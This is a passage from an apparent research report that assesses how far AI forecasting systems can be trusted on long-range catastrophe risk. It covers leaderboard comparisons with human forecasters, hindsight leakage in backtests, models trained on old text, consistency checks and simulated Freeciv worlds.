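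These simpler models lack the leading systems' tools, so 51.5 probably understates how well AIRO's models could do without market prices. But there is no well-informed market price for extinction by 2100. The closest substitutes are long-debated published estimates, and a model that relies on market prices when it has them may well rely on those estimates instead.

### The Metaculus Cup and a fairer match

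The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition with about fifty questions, open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI system from Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had together raised more than $15 million.

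The Cup is a poor controlled comparison of humans and AI. Anyone can enter, so the humans are not necessarily the best available. Participants earn the most points by being closest to the truth for longest, which favours a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. Luck also affects the rankings: according to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the humans in the spring top ten were repeating their performance partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped from the top ten to 40th. Telling the Future (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

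Metaculus runs a stricter match in its FutureEval series. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. In spring 2026, both teams were scored on the same 99 questions. The table shows the bots' average score relative to the professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and on a yes-or-no question, −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability the bots did.

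| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots improved abruptly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' remaining lead is far from statistically significant. But four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer. Adding more bots to a team did not make it better, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1, presumably because the weak ones lowered the average.

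Two quite different comparisons, one with an outdated human baseline and one with a current one, provide good evidence that the best AI systems and the best people are close in accuracy when forecasting a few months ahead.

### Long deadlines and small probabilities

No ForecastBench dataset question with a deadline longer than one year has resolved. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the first three-year questions will resolve in July 2027, the five-year questions in 2029 and the ten-year questions in 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

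The superforecasters' results give a rough idea of the mix of deadlines among scored forecasts. Karger and colleagues scored 422 of the superforecasters' dataset forecasts, at deadlines of up to 180 days. By August 2026 the number was 521, and the extra 99 are about what the one-year deadline would add. If that explains them, 19% of the scored dataset forecasts had a one-year deadline and none had a longer one. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered, 33 still had no score after two years, probably including those with the most distant deadlines.

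The three-year results will be less informative about AI than about people. The models that answered in 2024 included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which few people would now use for forecasting. A system submitted in 2026 will not have a three-year record until 2029, when it will probably be obsolete too.

Some evidence on how accuracy changes with the deadline comes from human forecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, believes that humans are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, but according to the Hindustan Times article, AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

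ForecastBench provides more evidence on small probabilities. About half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The published figure combines the two ends, so the share under 5% could be anything up to half. But being badly wrong about such questions barely worsens a forecaster's score. If half the questions concerned events with a true probability of 1%, and a forecaster gave each of those events 4%, their average Brier score would be 0.00045 worse, which is under 3% of the margin by which the superforecasters beat the market.

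Researchers could learn more by checking calibration on these near-certain questions separately. Some AI systems have answered about 3,000 market questions that have resolved, so perhaps 1,500 were near-certain. If a system gave the unlikely outcome a 2% chance on each of those and was well calibrated, about 30 of the unlikely outcomes would occur, and any count from 19 to 41 would be consistent with good calibration. The check would therefore show whether outcomes given a 2% chance happen between 1.3% and 2.7% of the time. At 0.1%, the expected count is only 1.5, too few to learn much from. Since the systems were given the market price, the check would also have to distinguish their own calibration from the market's.

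### Forecasting AI itself

Astral Codex Ten writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Its latest example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these mathematical problems. It is too early to call the forecast a failure, as the blog does. A claimed proof is only a solution if it survives checking by other mathematicians, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Whether the forecast missed may therefore depend on whether the question asked for an announcement, an accepted proof or an award.

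Other misses are clearer. Metaculus's forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup, and one did. Superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in 2025. These were human forecasts, though, and a good forecaster will sometimes give 15% to things that happen. Still, it is worrying that the forecasters keep underestimating AI.

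One explanation is that forecasters made a single large mistake, which was to underestimate the general pace of AI progress between 2022 and 2026. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so this mistake would have led them to underestimate progress in mathematics, coding and forecasting. Counting each miss separately would exaggerate how bad their record is, and future errors could be overestimates or underestimates.

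The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method doesn't work for questions about AI. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for present circumstances, while people who reason from one big idea tend to do badly. But in AI, one big idea, that models improve predictably with more computing power, has predicted progress better than base rates have. If that continues, an AI forecaster trained and prompted to behave like a good human forecaster will keep making the same mistake.

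The timing of the misses slightly favours the second explanation. A forecaster who was surprised in 2023 could adjust in 2024, and the next error should then have been as likely to be too high as too low. If that were true every year, four yearly underestimates in a row would have a one in 16 chance. This is only weak evidence, because people who compile lists of forecasting failures in AI are usually looking for underestimates.

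The problem could arise from how the bots are prompted. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them to lean towards the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for most elections and wars, but probably bad for AI benchmarks. Metaculus could easily test this by removing the sentence and comparing the bots' scores on AI questions with their scores on all other questions.

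Telling a model to adopt the opposite view doesn't seem to fix the bias. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to pretend it expects very fast progress raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

This bias would probably make catastrophe forecasts too low. AIRO's models raised their forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 about 40% when they assumed faster progress over just six months, so underestimating progress for years could have a much larger effect.

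### From a good record this year to a forecast for 2100

AIRO's models estimate a 12.3% risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Trusting that estimate because AI systems do well on forecasting leaderboards requires several premises, some of which have much better evidence than others.

1. *AI forecasters match the best people on questions that resolve within months.* ForecastBench and FutureEval both support this for the best specialised systems. AIRO uses general-purpose models, which are probably somewhat behind.
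2. *They can do this without a good forecast to copy.* FutureEval gives partial support, since the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers, although they could search for prices on similar questions elsewhere.
3. *Their skill lasts from months to decades.* ForecastBench can't yet test this beyond a year. The 25-year study of borders and nuclear weapons found some lasting skill, but in human specialists.
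4. *Their skill extends to unprecedented events with small probabilities.* Existing data could test calibration at around 2%, but only on ordinary events.
5. *Their skill extends to AI.* The record so far points the other way.
6. *Forecasters who do well in the short run are also better judges of catastrophe.* In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with people's estimates of the risks by 2100, so it gave no reason to prefer the low estimates to the high ones.

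If any of these premises is false, the leaderboard is no longer a reason to believe the 12.3% figure, but we still wouldn't know whether the figure is too high or too low. The last premise would be in doubt even if an AI imitated a superforecaster perfectly, because nobody knows whether superforecasters are right about 2100.

### Weighting forecasters by milestones

Researchers could weight each long-run forecast by the forecaster's accuracy on intermediate milestones rather than by general forecasting skill. For AI catastrophe, these milestones might include the capabilities of models in 2028 or the damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks by 2030. The standard method multiplies each forecaster's starting weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If two forecasters started with equal weights, one who gave 30% to a milestone that was reached would end up with three times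 the weight of one who gave 10%.

The Persuasion Tournament shows how much depends on the choice of milestones. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, so weighting the two groups equally gives 3.5%.

| Milestones used | Weight of experts to superforecasters | Combined risk of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 3.5% |
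| Four AI questions, treated as independent | 65 to 1 | 5.9% |
| Four AI questions, treated as one surprise | 2.8 to 1 | 4.7% |
| All 38 resolved questions | About 1 to 1 | About 3.5% |

The experts did better on the four AI questions, which are the three language-model tests and the Mathematical Olympiad. Treating these as a single surprise replaces 65 with its fourth root, about 2.8, which is probably closer to the truth. Including the questions about hydrogen prices and carbon removal makes the weights roughly equal again. The AI questions seem more relevant to extinction from AI, but someone who chose them after seeing the results could also be choosing the answer. Researchers should therefore fix the milestones and the weighting rule in advance.

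The method also works only if people who disagree about 2100 disagree about the milestones. If they don't, a more elaborate weighting formula won't help, because the milestone results can't show whose forecast for 2100 is better. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, even the best question about events by 2030 would have barely narrowed the gap between the two sides.

AI forecasters pose an additional problem because developers replace them quickly. A model that makes forecasts in 2026 may be gone before its 2030 milestones resolve, and its successor may not deserve the weight the old model earned. Milestones that resolve sooner partly avoid this problem. For example, the institute can soon score the AIRO models' predictions of how capable AI will be in March 2027. If the models that expected the fastest progress are the most accurate, their catastrophe forecasts should get more weight,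 though one result should not change the weights much.

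## Tests on past events and tests for contradiction

Questions about past events could in principle test an AI's forecasts over decades, but its training data may already contain the answers. Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other. They can be applied even to forecasts of extinction, but a forecaster can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### How the future leaks into a backtest

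In a backtest, researchers have a model forecast from a past date and score it against what happened. *Forecasting Future World Events With Neural Networks* introduced an early dataset that paired thousands of tournament questions with news articles sorted by date, so that a model could read only what people could have read at the time. The safest backtests use events after the model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends. But current models have recent cut-offs, so these tests cover only months. To test a 25-year forecast this way in 2026, a researcher would need a model whose training text ended in 2001. The alternative is to tell a current model to pretend it is 2001.

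Even the stated cut-off is only a guide to what a model's training data contains. GPT-4o has an official cut-off of October 2023, and its answers normally disclaim knowledge of later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a prompt gave the cut-off as November, the model correctly dated a meeting between Biden and Xi to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

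A small amount of leaked knowledge can improve a score a lot. Suppose a model without leaked knowledge would give 10% to an event that then happened, and leaked text moves its forecast 30% of the way to the truth. The forecast rises to 37%, and its Brier score falls from 0.81 to 0.40, about half the original error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of its Brier score. The gain is largest for outcomes that surprised people, which is a serious problem for testing catastrophe forecasts on past disasters.

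Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. One such document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, which is more than half of superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market on ForecastBench.

Researchers usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores before and after its cut-off. Zhang and Stadie show that this check doesn't work. It flagged four of five leading models on questions that had all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cut-offs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. They did better on the older questions because a model legitimately has more information about the period near its cut-off. A comparison with forecasts that other models had made in real time revealed a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's score at its cut-off,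 which is good evidence of leakage. Similar tests found no significant leakage in five other models, but they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 or more.

Search engines also leak later information, because web pages change without changing their dates and today's ranking algorithms reflect what later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018. The Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those results would give a strong hint to a model asked to forecast pandemic risk as if it were 2018.

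The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a "no" would not be certain until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, had this flaw. When researchers write questions from old news, they can also include ones that nobody would have thought to ask unless the event had happened, such as whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

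### The fake date tests

The easiest remedy is to instruct a model to ignore everything after a certain date. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, tested whether models can do this. The researchers gave three open models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) the latest US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and requested a forecast of one of them a year ahead. One prompt gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005. The other gave the same figures with a false date, 15 February 2030. Both prompts included an instruction to use no knowledge of the world after May 2002, apart from the figures provided. A model that followed this instruction should give the same range of answers to both prompts, since it would use no other information about 2005 or 2030.

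The researchers repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, with 100 answers to each prompt. All three models failed for all three variables, and their answers differed most around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. With the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession. With the date 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

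The models' explanations did not always reveal the problem. Kimi-K2 often cited events that it was supposed to ignore, such as the stress in the financial system. DeepSeek often gave arguments that seemed to need no hindsight, but its forecasts still changed with the date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking a model's rationale for later knowledge claim by claim, which could therefore miss some leakage.

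This doesn't prove that the models used the actual outcomes, because most of the forbidden knowledge in their explanations came from the three years before the forecast date, and a real forecaster would have had it. In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the knowledge limit up to the forecast date. The models failed again, but either knowledge of the future or legitimate knowledge of the recent past could have caused this failure. In at least one clear case of hindsight, Qwen3 was forecasting from August 2008 but cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

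One weakness of the tests is that a model might respond to the date itself. For example, Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for such effects and found them usually, but not always, too small to explain the results. They used one style of prompt and no reasoning models, so other set-ups might do better. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) also reports that telling a modern model to adopt an earlier cut-off doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events.

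It is less clear how much this knowledge improves economic forecasts. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) compared modern models with models trained only on text from before a fixed date. When asked about past economic growth and given only a date, even models whose training text couldn't have included the answer scored up to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, probably because they had picked up a general sense of good and bad periods. On real-time estimates of growth, any advantage the modern models got from hindsight was too small to detect with the available data. So leakage may change a model's forecasts without making them measurably more accurate, at least on ordinary economic questions.

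Another remedy is to disguise past events. *SocietyBench* (2026) replaces every name and shifts every date so that the model can't tell which real event it is forecasting. This should work well for a minor political scandal, but it would be much harder to disguise a virus that closes schools on every continent.

### Models trained only on old text

A model can't recall events that were absent from its training data. Astral Codex Ten describes the "dream experimental setup" for long-run questions as removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then asking it to forecast. Several teams have built something close to this by training models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces a set of models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists most of the other models of this kind.

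| Model | Training text ends | Years of later events by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 113 |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates from 1913 to 1946 | 80 to 113 |
| talkie | 1930 | About 95 |
| ChronoGPT | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | 2 to 27 |
| TiMaGPT | Years from 2011 to 2022 | 4 to 15 |

People have asked talkie, the largest of the historical models, about war and the distant future. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answer was that there would be no second world war, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away." The answer also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and listed China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, the year after the model's training data ends. Because the answer included no probability, we can count it as a failure or as a partial success. Muehlhauser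 found the same problem with old human forecasts.

Talkie's predictions for 2026 are worse. They include a Europe of a billion people and steamships that take ten days to travel between London and New York. Ocean liners already crossed the Atlantic in under a week in 1930, so the model was probably repeating nineteenth-century predictions rather than extrapolating from the world of 1930.

The quantitative tests measure surprise, which is how improbable an event's description is according to a model. Talkie's developers used almost 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose sharply for events after 1930, peaked for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested TypewriterLM and similar models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It also found more surprise after the models' cut-offs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly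 flat. These results are useful evidence that the cut-offs mostly work, but they don't measure how well the models forecast. Surprise could be high for the atomic bomb whether a model's view of the future in 1930 was sensible or silly.

None of these tests scores probabilities for events decades ahead. Researchers have mainly used the models with recent cut-offs for economic and financial prediction over much shorter periods. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be without leakage, since the models are much weaker than current ones.

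The historical models are weak in large part because usable old text is scarce. Talkie's developers trained it on 260 billion tokens, which they had to recover from scanned pages. They found that, with the same computing power, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, talkie's chat version scores 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie forecast badly, it might simply be because it is a poor model.

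Even talkie's training includes some later information. A 1925 book may include a preface from 1960, and The Decoder reports that the filter missed information about Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations. The developers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, which they acknowledge introduces some modern habits.

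### What nine decades could show

If a much better model with a 1930 cut-off gave well-calibrated probabilities for wars, borders, populations and inventions up to 2026, that would be the best evidence so far that an AI forecaster's skill can last for decades. Researchers could also measure how quickly the model's accuracy falls by comparing its forecasts for 1940 with its forecasts for 1980. At present, the closest evidence that forecasting skill can last that long is the 25-year study of human forecasts.

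But the period contains only nine full decades, and their events are not independent. The answers to hundreds of questions about Europe in 1950 would depend on whether there had been a second world war. Training more models with cut-offs in 1913 or 1946 wouldn't help much, because they would be tested on mostly the same history.

Nine decades also provide too little evidence to test forecasts of global catastrophe. No catastrophe has killed a tenth of humanity since 1930 (the Second World War killed about 3%). AIRO's 8.5% risk by 2050 from any cause is equivalent to roughly 4% per decade. If the risk were 4% per decade, there would be a 69% chance of nine decades without a catastrophe, compared with 96% if it were 0.4%. The record is therefore only 1.4 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one.

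The historical record also comes only from survivors, so the correct answer to every backtest question about human extinction is "no", however great the danger was. A milder version of this bias affects the texts used for training, because later generations chose which books to reprint and digitise, and a warning that came true was more likely to survive than one that didn't. A model trained on those texts could therefore seem to forecast better than a well-read person could have in 1930.

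Tests on past events are even less informative about forecasts of AI risk, because no period before 2026 contains machines that could take over the world. Researchers can create some of the missing variety by simulating worlds, but not by searching more historical records.

### Rules that a set of forecasts must obey

Consistency checks avoid all these problems because they compare a model's forecasts only with one another. For catastrophe forecasts, the main rules are:

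- **Deadlines.** A later deadline can't lower the probability. A catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100.
- **Causes.** One cause can't exceed all causes. The risk of an AI catastrophe can't be higher than the risk of any catastrophe.
- **Opposites.** The probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%.
- **Conditions.** The probability that *A* and *C* both happen must equal the probability of *A* times the probability of *C* if *A* happens.

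The last rule is the easiest to break without noticing. Suppose someone asks a model four questions in separate conversations and gets these answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI outperform people at almost all work by 2035? | 40% |
| If it does, will there be a global catastrophe by 2050? | 15% |
| If it doesn't, will there be a global catastrophe by 2050? | 2% |
| Will there be a global catastrophe by 2050? | 5% |

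Each answer looks plausible, but the first three imply a total risk of

0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.02 = 7.2%,

so the fourth can't be right if the others are. Even if the risk without advanced AI were zero, the total would have to be at least 6%.

The check shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but not which one. Any one of three changes would make the answers consistent: raising the total to 7.2%, lowering the risk given advanced AI from 15% to 9.5%, or lowering the chance of advanced AI from 40% to about 23%. These changes would have very different implications for a government deciding whether to slow AI development.

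One way to measure inconsistency is by how much money a bettor could make from it. If a model gives a 6% probability to a catastrophe caused by AI and 5% to a catastrophe from any cause, a bettor can sell it a $1 bet on the first for 6 cents and buy a $1 bet on the second for 5 cents. The bettor keeps the 1 cent difference whatever happens. If AI causes a catastrophe, the two $1 payments cancel out, and if only something else does, the bettor gains another dollar. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are inconsistent.

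### How often models break the rules

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this measure to 15 models. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, the models answered 14 overlapping questions about the stock's return the next day. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the money staked against the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20% against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% in 48 of the 100 cases.

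GPT-OSS-120B became much less consistent when the prompt included an irrelevant note from a user with no forecasting knowledge whose gut feeling was "around 70%". Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt removed nearly all of the inconsistency. Testers should put catastrophe questions in separate conversations, because a model that sees them together can give numbers that fit each other even if its estimates of the risk are unstable.

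Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a single day's stock return two, five and ten years ahead. GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was three to four times as high as for the next day's return, but no higher at ten years than at two. Stock returns are very different from extinction, but this shows that researchers can check forecasts for consistency on questions that won't resolve for a decade.

The violations were larger for a forecaster that searches the news. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave a GPT-5.1 system questions from ForecastBench and related questions written by another model. These included each question's opposite, sets of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. The reported squared errors suggest that the system's probabilities for an event and its opposite, which should add up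 to 100%, were typically off by about 22 percentage points in total, and those for a set of alternatives by about 47. Violations in the chains, which most closely match the rules on deadlines and causes, averaged about 2 points. An error of that size would hardly matter for an election forecast of 60%, but it could be larger than the whole forecast for a rare catastrophe.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and reconcile the two. This reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The system's date-limited search may have leaked some outcomes, but the forecasts before and after reconciliation drew on the same research, so the comparison is still fairly good evidence.

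Most of the gain in accuracy came from the reasoning. Without it, the improvement fell to 2.7%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved accuracy by 2.8%, while having an untrained language model reconcile them made accuracy 4% worse. Both methods removed every violation. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy by 6.6% but left about half of the inconsistency in place.

Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities away from 50%, increased violations among alternatives and opposites by 28% in the same experiment. This could affect catastrophe forecasts too. For example, if five mutually exclusive causes have a 1% risk each and the total risk is 5%, raising all the odds to the power of 1.5 reduces each cause to 0.1% and the total to 1.2%. The five causes then add up to only 0.5%.

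### Consistent forecasts can still be wrong

More consistent models tend to be more accurate. In the stock experiment, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and Andrews and Sarkar note that earlier work by Daniel Paleka and others also found a positive relationship. But the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Leakage may also have contributed to the correlation, since some models had training cut-offs after the dates in the test. A model that has memorised the outcome can correctly answer 0% or 100% to every question, making its forecasts both perfectly accurate and perfectly consistent.

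Even if models with more consistent forecasts are also more accurate on ordinary questions, that accuracy may not extend to extinction. Better models are probably better at both arithmetic and ordinary forecasting, so a consistency score partly measures general ability. Giving extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100 is a good reason to distrust a model, but avoiding that contradiction is a much weaker reason to trust one.

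AIRO's launch forecasts pass the simplest checks. The medians rise with each later deadline, and the risk from AI is always below the risk from all causes. But the forecasts would also pass if every catastrophe probability on the dashboard, including the conditional ones, were ten times lower, so passing doesn't show whether the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 12.3% or 1.23%.

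## Long-range forecasts in simulated worlds

Researchers can play a strategy game many times from the same position, which they can't do with history. Freeciv is a free computer game modelled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilizations found cities, develop technologies, trade and fight for hundreds of turns. Researchers can save a game partway through, let the computer finish it a thousand times with different luck, and count how often each outcome occurs. They can also change one thing in the saved game, such as a civilization's form of government, and play on from both versions to see what difference the change makes.

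Replays would be most useful for testing small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a civilization a 1% chance of collapse and another gives it 0.1%. A thousand replays should produce about ten collapses if the first is right and about one if the second is. The Forecasting Research Institute hasn't yet scored AI forecasters this way. Its Freeciv benchmark, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), scores each forecast against a single continuation of the game, and the paper leaves repeated replays for future work. The results so far come from long-range forecasts across several games and from altered copies of the same game.

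### How the test works

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) use this benchmark, which they call FBSim, to ask whether better models make better long-range forecasts. Computer-controlled civilizations play one another, and a program stops each game at turn 60 and converts the position into a text report of about 350 lines. The report lists each civilization's money, cities, territory and technologies, how these have changed since the first turn, and the main events. The outcomes can't be in any model's training data, because the program generates each world from scratch.

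The models forecast six quantities for a civilization: its treasury, territory, population, number of cities, number of technologies and overall score. They forecast each one at seven dates, 30 turns apart, from turn 90 (H1) to turn 270 (H7). The last forecast is for 210 turns ahead, three and a half times the length of the history in the report. The main result covers 28 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, which Merrill and colleagues rank by the same capabilities index used to select AIRO's panel. AIRO's launch models are all newer.

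For each quantity, a model states five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th). If its 90th percentile for the treasury is 5,000 coins, it is giving a 90% chance that the treasury will be at or below 5,000. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) then does for the whole distribution what the Brier score does for one yes-or-no question. For every threshold *z*, the forecast implies a probability *F*(*z*) that the outcome will be no higher than *z*. The score adds up the squared errors across all thresholds:

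CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − **1**[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*,

where *y* is the actual outcome and **1**[*y* ≤ *z*] is 1 if *y* is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster is certain of a single number, the score is simply the distance between that number and the outcome.

### Better models made worse forecasts at long range

More capable models forecast more accurately at horizon H1 (rank correlation between capability and accuracy +0.67) but tended to do worse at H7 (−0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The H7 interval only just excludes zero, and it reflects only the choice of models, because Merrill and colleagues resampled the models and kept the games fixed. The questions, 330 at each horizon, seem to be the same set that Lee and colleagues report as coming from only 11 game worlds, and a different 11 might give a noticeably different correlation.

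The result also depends heavily on one of the six quantities.

| Quantity | Correlation at H7 |
|---|---|
| Treasury | −0.46 |
| Territory | −0.36 |
| Population | −0.12 |
| Number of cities | −0.10 |
| Overall score | +0.12 |
| Number of technologies | +0.22 |

The first four can grow quickly and then fall sharply, while a civilization never loses technologies. But only the treasury result is statistically significant by itself, and treasuries are volatile in these games, falling by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of worlds. Across the other three quantities, the correlation at H7 was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

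The evidence from outside the game is stronger. Merrill and colleagues gave the models unlabelled series of numbers. Some came from simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially until a public-health intervention, and others were real data that behave similarly. The control series grew linearly and then crashed.

| Series | Correlation at long range |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
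| Straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities after 2005 | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | −0.42 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 |

A crash therefore makes capable models do worse only if the growth before it is faster than linear. The influenza series fit this explanation, since flu outbreaks grew less explosively than the worst measles outbreaks.

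The measles result is the most convincing of those from real-world data. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that growth had ended in each, so those results can't show how often the problem would occur in practice. For measles, they used every pre-vaccine season with adequate data, 1,339 series in all. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse after 16 weeks.

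### A treasury that doubles until it collapses

A small example shows how noticing a pattern can make a forecast worse. Suppose a treasury held 25, 50 and 100 coins in the last three periods. In each future period, it has a 30% chance of falling to zero and staying there; otherwise it doubles. One forecaster sees that it last rose by 50 and adds 50 for each future period. A more perceptive one notices the doubling and extrapolates it. A third knows the risk of collapse and gives the true probabilities. The last three columns show their average CRPS.

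| Periods ahead | Chance of no collapse | Treasury if no collapse | Adds 50 | Doubles | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 200 | 80 | 60 | 42 |
| 2 | 49% | 400 | 200 | 204 | 100 |
| 3 | 34% | 800 | 353 | 526 | 180 |
| 7 | 8% | 12,800 | 1,430 | 11,746 | 967 |

The perceptive forecaster is more accurate than the crude one over one period, matches it over two, and has eight times its error over seven. Both ignore the risk of collapse, but the crude forecaster also underestimates growth, which happens to offset the omission. Weaker models may likewise beat stronger ones at long range because their errors offset each other, which would be a poor reason to use a weaker model.

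### Which part of the forecast goes wrong

Real models give ranges rather than single numbers, so Merrill and colleagues scored each percentile separately using the pinball loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for every unit by which it falls short. Overestimates therefore add less loss per unit, but a large one can still produce a large loss. In the example, if the treasury collapses to zero, a forecaster with a 90th percentile of 12,800 has a loss of 1,280, while one with a 90th percentile of 450 has a loss of 45.

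The more capable models lost their advantage at the 90th percentile. On the four quantities that can collapse, the correlation for that percentile fell from +0.78 at H1 to −0.57 at H7, while the correlation for the 10th percentile hardly changed. The more capable models detected the growth and raised the top of their range to follow it, so it was much too high when the growth ended.

The more capable models gave wider ranges, so "overconfidence" is not quite the right word for this. Their 90th percentiles were also better calibrated in one sense. Across all the models, only 61% of outcomes at H7 fell below the 90th percentile, and the more capable models came closer to the correct 90%. They were right more often but incurred larger penalties when they were wrong, so they must have raised the top of the range too far, or on the wrong series.

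The forecasts were also wrong at the bottom of the range. Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes at H6 and H7 fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. This error is arguably more worrying for catastrophe forecasts, because the models gave far too little probability to a collapse, although it doesn't explain why better models did worse. However, these collapses happen in most games, and a model could underestimate the probability of common collapses and still overestimate that of rare ones.

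### What prompting changed

Adding the sentence "the current trend may or may not continue" to the prompt didn't help much. Merrill and colleagues found that the correlation stayed at −0.60 for COVID-19 and −0.50 for hyperinflation, and weakened to −0.26 for house prices.

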